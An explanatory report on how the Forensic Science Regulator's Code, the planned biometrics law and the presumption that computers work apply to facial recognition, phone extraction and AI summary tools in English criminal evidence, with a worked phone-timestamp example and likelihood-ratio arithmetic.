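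These tools also undergo some scientific testing outside the Code. The Home Office requires independent bias testing of any police facial recognition algorithm it funds, and every force has a legal duty to understand bias in the technology it uses. The National Physical Laboratory has tested both the algorithm that all forces use for retrospective searches and its planned replacement. These tests measure only the algorithm, whereas validation under the Code would cover the whole method, including the quality of the images officers submit and how they choose among the candidate matches.

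Data protection law applies to number-plate recognition, transcription and AI summaries wherever they involve personal data. Number-plate cameras also come under the Home Secretary's Surveillance Camera Code of Practice. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, supports responsible police use of facial recognition. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) argued that data protection law must remain central to how the country governs these technologies. Because compliance has been uneven, the ICO in August urged forces using facial recognition to follow its recommendations on data governance (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*).

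### The planned law on biometrics

The consultation ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. The single oversight body it proposed would probably build on the roles of the Regulator and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of biometrics and public cameras. The body might set standards for scientific validity, investigate misuse and issue compliance notices. But the Home Office said that it was not proposing to change how the 2021 Act regulates forensic science, and that it would not necessarily regulate every biometric tool like forensic evidence.

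The consultation also asked whether the new law should cover software that infers emotions or actions from people's movements, and software that recognises objects such as bags and vehicles. One of its examples was a search of hundreds of hours of CCTV for a suspect's jacket. A forensic unit doing that work might already have to validate its software under the Code, so the new law could subject it to two sets of standards.

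The government published its response on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises legislation covering the police and other public bodies, and an independent body that will "consolidate and expand" existing oversight roles. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), this body will be able to seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. Police technologies will need independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, and the government will write a statutory code of practice in consultation with the new body. A new algorithm for retrospective searches will be available to forces in 2027. The announcement leaves open what will happen to the Forensic Science Regulator.

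William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but listed several gaps. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will decide whether a particular application works well enough, how national technical standards will emerge, and whether the new body will have adequate resources. As of 17 November, the government had yet to lay before Parliament the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new powers.

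### Should the exclusions remain?

The best reason for leaving facial recognition searches outside the Code is that they produce leads rather than evidence. An officer who stops someone after an alert can look at the person, ask for identification and let them go. If the case reaches court and the identification is disputed, an expert can make a comparison that the Code does cover. Requiring accreditation for every search would also heavily burden forces that already struggle to validate their phone tools. A specialised regulator may also be better at dealing with privacy and discrimination.

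One argument against excluding investigative tools from the Code is that the 2021 Act does not require it. The Act's definition of forensic science activities and its enforcement powers both extend to investigations, even if nothing reaches a court, so the exclusion is a policy choice. An early error can also have serious consequences. The Metropolitan Police attributed 962 arrests to live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025, and a person arrested by mistake has lost their liberty before any expert sees the images.

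The legal reform charity JUSTICE (2026) argued in its consultation response that the new law should define its scope by a tool's purpose and function, and cover any tool that law enforcement uses to identify, classify, match, monitor or profile people, or to infer information about them. That scope might well include an AI summary that led detectives to treat someone as a conspirator, whoever had asked for it. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation's *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) agreed with the government that the present framework does not give the police or the public enough confidence.

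The exclusion is easier to defend for live facial recognition than for AI summaries. After a false alert, an officer meets the person and can notice the mistake, and the government has committed to independent testing and a new watchdog. If a summary omits a message, the detective has no sign that anything is missing, and the November announcement was mainly about facial recognition. The Regulator could narrow the exclusion in version 3 to investigators who read the extracted material themselves. Summarising software would then need validation, but a detective could still read a suspect's messages without counting as a forensic practitioner.

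## What happens when evidence does not comply

Suppose the police force in the phone example installs the new release of its extraction tool without revalidating the method. A practitioner copies a suspect's phone and finds the message "He's just leaving." Because of the summer-time fault, the report gives the time as 22:40 instead of 23:40, so a message sent after the attack looks like a tip-off. The Code does not keep this report from a jury. The practitioner has to disclose the failure to revalidate, and the lawyers and the judge then decide what to do about it.

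### The declaration and its annex

Any report meant to support the judicial process must state whether the work complied with the Code. The duty covers statements of fact as well as expert opinion, but oral and interim reports are exempt. Under the March 2026 issue of the Forensic Science Regulator's declarations guidance, the practitioner must declare non-compliance if any aspect of the reported work does not comply.

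A practitioner whose evidence does not comply with the Code must declare this and attach an annex covering the competence of the people involved, the validity of the method, its documentation, the equipment and the working environment. The guidance includes a blank table for the annex. The practitioner answers yes or no under each heading and, for every no, lists the main actions that reduced the risk, ideally no more than three. The practitioner then states whether, in their opinion, the evidence is reliable. If they cannot say that it is, they should consider whether to report it at all.

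The value of an annex depends on the checks it describes. The practitioner might write that they compared 20 extracted times with the times on the handset's screen and found no differences. If all 20 messages were from February, the check would have missed the summer-time fault, and a reader could spot the weakness only if the annex gave the dates. The Regulator also wants annexes to be succinct, so the practitioner has to judge which details matter.

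The practitioner makes the declaration personally, "to the best of my knowledge and belief". If the force's IT department had installed the release overnight without telling anyone, the practitioner could honestly have declared compliance. The guidance makes organisations responsible for keeping their practitioners informed of such changes. Under the Criminal Practice Directions, which supplement the rules of criminal procedure, an expert who later finds that a report needs correcting must tell the commissioning party immediately and confirm it in writing.

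Some units had been adding their own "accreditation declarations". In *Regulator's notification 03-2025* (2025), the Forensic Science Regulator told them to stop and warned that claiming compliance based on an accreditation the Code does not require for that activity would mislead the justice system. The Regulator promised to investigate anyone who did so.

In many cases the police first send the defence a short summary, called a streamlined forensic report, and invite them to admit its findings. The declaration in the report comes from the organisation rather than an individual. If the defence admits a finding at this stage, such as the time of a message, it may never be tested.

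### How prosecutors and courts treat the report

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) tells its lawyers not to reject evidence simply because it does not comply with the Code. Its *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 and the Forensic Science Regulator's Code* says the issue will often be how much weight the evidence deserves rather than whether a court should admit it. The CPS wrote this guidance for version 1 of the Code, but the principle does not depend on the version.

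Prosecutors should read the annex and consider how much of the case rests on the evidence, whether the defence disputes it, and whether other evidence supports it. If the message is the only sign that the suspect helped the attackers, the CPS suggests a meeting with the expert and the officer in the case. Asking the police for a second forensic opinion may also be reasonable. But the CPS also says prosecutors can normally rely on a declaration and need to enquire further only in limited circumstances, such as when another expert raises a query. Prosecutors would therefore probably not question an honest but mistaken declaration of compliance.

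Section 4 of the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 makes the Code admissible in criminal and civil proceedings. A court "may in particular take into account a failure" to follow the Code when it decides a question in the proceedings. The Act does not define "question", though the CPS expects it to mean admissibility or weight. Breaking the Code does not in itself make anyone liable to civil or criminal proceedings. The CPS guidance lists relevant factors, but the list was a prediction because the courts had not yet explained how they would apply the section.

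The courts have a separate test for expert opinion, which must be relevant, outside the court's own knowledge, from a competent witness, and sufficiently reliable. Criminal Practice Direction 7.1.2 lists factors that a court may consider in judging reliability. The unit's validation library can help with some of them.

| Factor | Help from validation records |
|---|---|
| Quality of the data and validity of the methods | Strong: the records contain the test data, criteria and results |
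| Precision and margin of uncertainty | Strong, if the tests resembled the case |
| Whether the method followed established practice | Strong: the records show which method the unit approved |
| How safe the expert's inferences are | Partial: error rates help, but the reasoning belongs to the case |
| Review by others with relevant expertise | Partial: an independent evaluator has checked the results |
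| Where the opinion lies in the range of expert opinion | Little |
| Whether the expert strayed outside their own field | None |
| Whether the expert had complete information about the case | None |

The force in the example has records only for the old release. Those records could still show that the method recovers messages, but not that the new release converts times correctly.

### Conclusions that rest on software output

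These factors concern opinion, but practitioners often report a phone extraction as fact. The Forensic Science Regulator's January 2026 guidance on interpretation and communication, FSR-GUI-0004, draws a fairly strict line between the two. A practitioner who reports finding no trace of a substance is stating a fact, but reporting that the substance was absent may go beyond the facts. By the same reasoning, "The software displayed a sent time of 22:40" is a fact, while "The suspect sent the message at 22:40" is an inference that depends on the software. Under the guidance, a practitioner should not issue a factual report if the reader needs an inference to understand or use it. Applied literally, this rule could turn many routine extraction reports into expert evidence.

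The guidance refers to statistical models rather than software, but its principles are clearly relevant to software output. Experts should base their evidence on validated methods, validated models where they use them, and suitable data. They should disclose enough for another expert to scrutinise the work, including the origin of the data and, where needed, the results of validation tests. They must also explain their reasoning in terms a jury can follow.

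For opinions that weigh two competing accounts, the Regulator prefers a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the findings would be under each account. Suppose facial comparison software gives two images a score of 0.93. The score alone does not show how strong the evidence is, so the unit also runs the software on ground truth data, which are pairs of images already known to show the same person or different people. It finds scores close to 0.93 in 8% of the same-person pairs and 0.04% of the different-person pairs. The expert needs these percentages to calculate the likelihood ratio, which is 0.08 ÷ 0.0004, or 200.

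If the data are good enough, the expert reports a ratio of this size to two significant figures. With more limited data, the expert gives only an order of magnitude, here between 100 and 1,000, and the matching phrase from a standard scale, "much more probable". An expert who relies on experience alone must say so, and nobody should convert the phrase back into a number.

The guidance supplies wording for reports that warns readers against the prosecutor's fallacy, which here would mean reading a ratio of 200 as showing that the suspect is 200 times more likely to be the robber than not. If 1,000 men, including the suspect, were equally likely to be the robber before the comparison, the odds against the suspect were 999 to 1. The comparison shortens them to about 5 to 1, a probability of roughly 17% that he is the robber. Under the guidance, experts should also make clear which question they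 have answered, since a phone extraction may show that a particular handset sent a message but not who was holding it.

Experts must also set out the likely range of opinion on the matter. When there is little relevant data and specialists disagree about a model's assumptions, the range is broad, and experts should say so in the report. The range will probably be broad for many new AI tools.

### The presumption that the computer was working

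The defence in the phone case also faces the presumption, applied by courts in England and Wales, that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. This presumption conflicts with the logic of the Code. If the defence shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on it must prove that it worked.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once let a party use a computer-produced document as evidence only if the party showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing the section, and the presumption that computers operate properly replaced it in 2000, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

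The Post Office cases exposed the danger of presuming that computers are reliable. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, based on false figures from the Post Office's Horizon accounting system. The defendants could in principle have rebutted the presumption. But according to *The presumption that computers are reliable*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, they could not readily see the effects of Horizon's bugs and had no way to give the court evidence of them.

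The Code reverses the order of proof by requiring a unit to produce evidence that its method works before using it on a case. It would probably not have helped the sub-postmasters, because Horizon was a business accounting system rather than a forensic method and the Code would not have applied to it. The presumption that computers work correctly matters most for such systems and for policing tools outside the Code, since the defence may have no validation records to examine.

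Even for regulated work, the two rules do not fully align. The defence in the phone case learns from the annex that nobody validated the new release, but an unvalidated tool can still work, so a judge might not treat the annex alone as evidence of a fault. The defence would be safer testing the same release on a July message whose time is known.

In its call for evidence, which ran from 21 January to 15 April 2025, the ministry asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, replied that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated, because the justice system now uses models whose outputs are probabilities. "Operating correctly" is hard to define for a system that is expected to be wrong some of the time. On its page in September 2026, the ministry still promised a summary of responses "in due course".

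The ministry proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records. It put mobile phone extraction reports in the second group. This classification is questionable because an extraction tool decodes and converts data, and the one-hour error arises in the conversion. If the government keeps this boundary, the presumption will still cover phone extractions and the Code will be the main safeguard.

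Peers tried to move faster. On 11 February, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) briefed Parliament on this amendment and one other. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment and proposed a narrower version on 10 March, which would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

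Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House that the minister seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament, he also repeated the minister's own examples of France, where digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and Germany, where systems must meet formal test protocols. He said that courts in both countries were still functioning. In the same debate, Lord Keen, for the Conservatives, complained that the government had already had enough time to consider the matter. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the second amendment too.

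### When the Regulator can step in

The Regulator can act against the unit that produced a report, but does not decide whether a court admits the report. Section 5 of the Act applies when the Regulator has reason to believe that someone may be carrying on a regulated activity in a way that creates a substantial risk of adversely affecting an investigation, or of impeding or prejudicing the course of justice.

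This test concerns risk, so a breach of the Code may not meet it. A force that updates its training records late breaches the Code without endangering anyone's trial. A tool that misdates every message sent in summer, across a whole force, probably would meet the test. Under the section's wording, it could do so even if the force had fully complied with the Code.

After an investigation, the Regulator can issue a compliance notice requiring the unit to take certain steps within a set period. The notice can also prohibit the unit from doing a named activity until the Regulator is satisfied. If a unit ignores the notice, the Regulator can ask a court for an injunction. Because forensic science activity includes presenting evidence, a prohibition could prevent an expert from testifying. The CPS describes this as the only provision in the Act that could do so.

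Prosecutors should treat evidence from a unit under a compliance notice with great caution until the Regulator confirms that the unit has fixed the problem. An investigation is weaker evidence of a problem, since it may find no fault, or one that does not affect the case. Prosecutors may still have to disclose the investigation to the defence.

### Compliance and capacity

It is hard to tell from the published totals how often courts face non-compliant digital evidence. The Forensic Science Regulator reported in December 2025 that 81 organisations had answered the compliance survey for July 2024 to July 2025. Of 63 organisations, 60 moved to version 2, and those 60 had the Code on their accreditation schedules for at least one activity, though not necessarily a digital one. Neither figure shows which police forces comply for DIG 100, the activity that covers phones and computers.

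FCN's *National Forensic Strategic Threat & Risk Assessment (ForSTRA) 2026*, the police's own risk assessment, published in July 2026, reports that forces understand the Code better than they did in 2023 but lack the capacity to achieve and maintain compliance. It also reports that compliance has developed unevenly without strong national oversight, and that UKAS has not always enforced the requirements uniformly.

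About 26,000 devices were waiting for forensic analysis, and waiting times had risen by 32% despite years of investment in digital forensics. Around 40% of digital forensic posts were vacant, compared with an industry benchmark of about 1.9%. Some digital forensic managers said that, for the first time, their budgets would not cover outside laboratories.

FCN conservatively estimates that digital units spend 4,500 days a year on validation, at a cost of more than £1.4 million. At 220 working days a year, that is about 20 full-time staff nationally, or roughly half a post for each of the 43 territorial forces. The full cost of compliance must be higher, because the estimate covers only validation. But half a post per force cannot explain much of a queue of 26,000 devices, and the vacancies look like a far larger cause.

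Forces could also save time without cutting checks. FCN's annual report (2026) describes shared work to validate Magnet AXIOM, a widely used examination tool, on Windows 11, so that each force does not have to repeat it. FCN also cites evidence that a significant proportion of digital examinations contribute nothing to an investigation's outcome, and it has £86,000 to develop better ways of choosing which devices to examine.

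The backlog also makes AI attractive. FCN has tested a tool that classified about 6,400 messages in 90 seconds to find those most likely to matter to an investigation. The annual report gives the speed but no error rate.

### Weight or exclusion

If courts admit non-compliant evidence, a force that skips validation saves staff time immediately and may lose nothing later. The annex is a weak deterrent because the practitioner who did the work also gives the opinion that it is reliable. Telling a jury to give the evidence less weight is also a weak remedy, because nobody has measured the error rate and the jury cannot know how much less to give. FCN reports that earlier concern about legal challenges over differing levels of compliance has largely subsided. The work may have improved, or forces may have learned that courts will accept non-compliant evidence.

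Automatic exclusion would lose sound evidence, sometimes for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A laboratory that moves to a new building needs fresh accreditation even if its staff and methods stay the same. The move could affect DNA work through contamination, but it would hardly affect a phone extraction. The rule would also have to apply to the defence, so if an unaccredited expert working for the suspect discovered the one-hour error, the court would have to ignore the discovery.

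A better rule would distinguish between the five headings in the annex. A lapse in documentation may not affect the result, but if a method has not been validated, nobody can be sure it works. In that case, if the defence disputes the result, the court could refuse to rely on the evidence until the prosecution shows that the method works, which in the phone case might take a day of test messages. Baroness Chakrabarti's second amendment would have had a similar effect. Judges can arguably refuse already under section 4 and the reliability test for expert opinion, but the Act does not require them to.

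This approach still depends on someone raising a challenge. The suspect in the phone case may remember sending the message after the attack and can say so. If the tool had failed to recover a message the suspect had forgotten, neither side would know there was anything to dispute.
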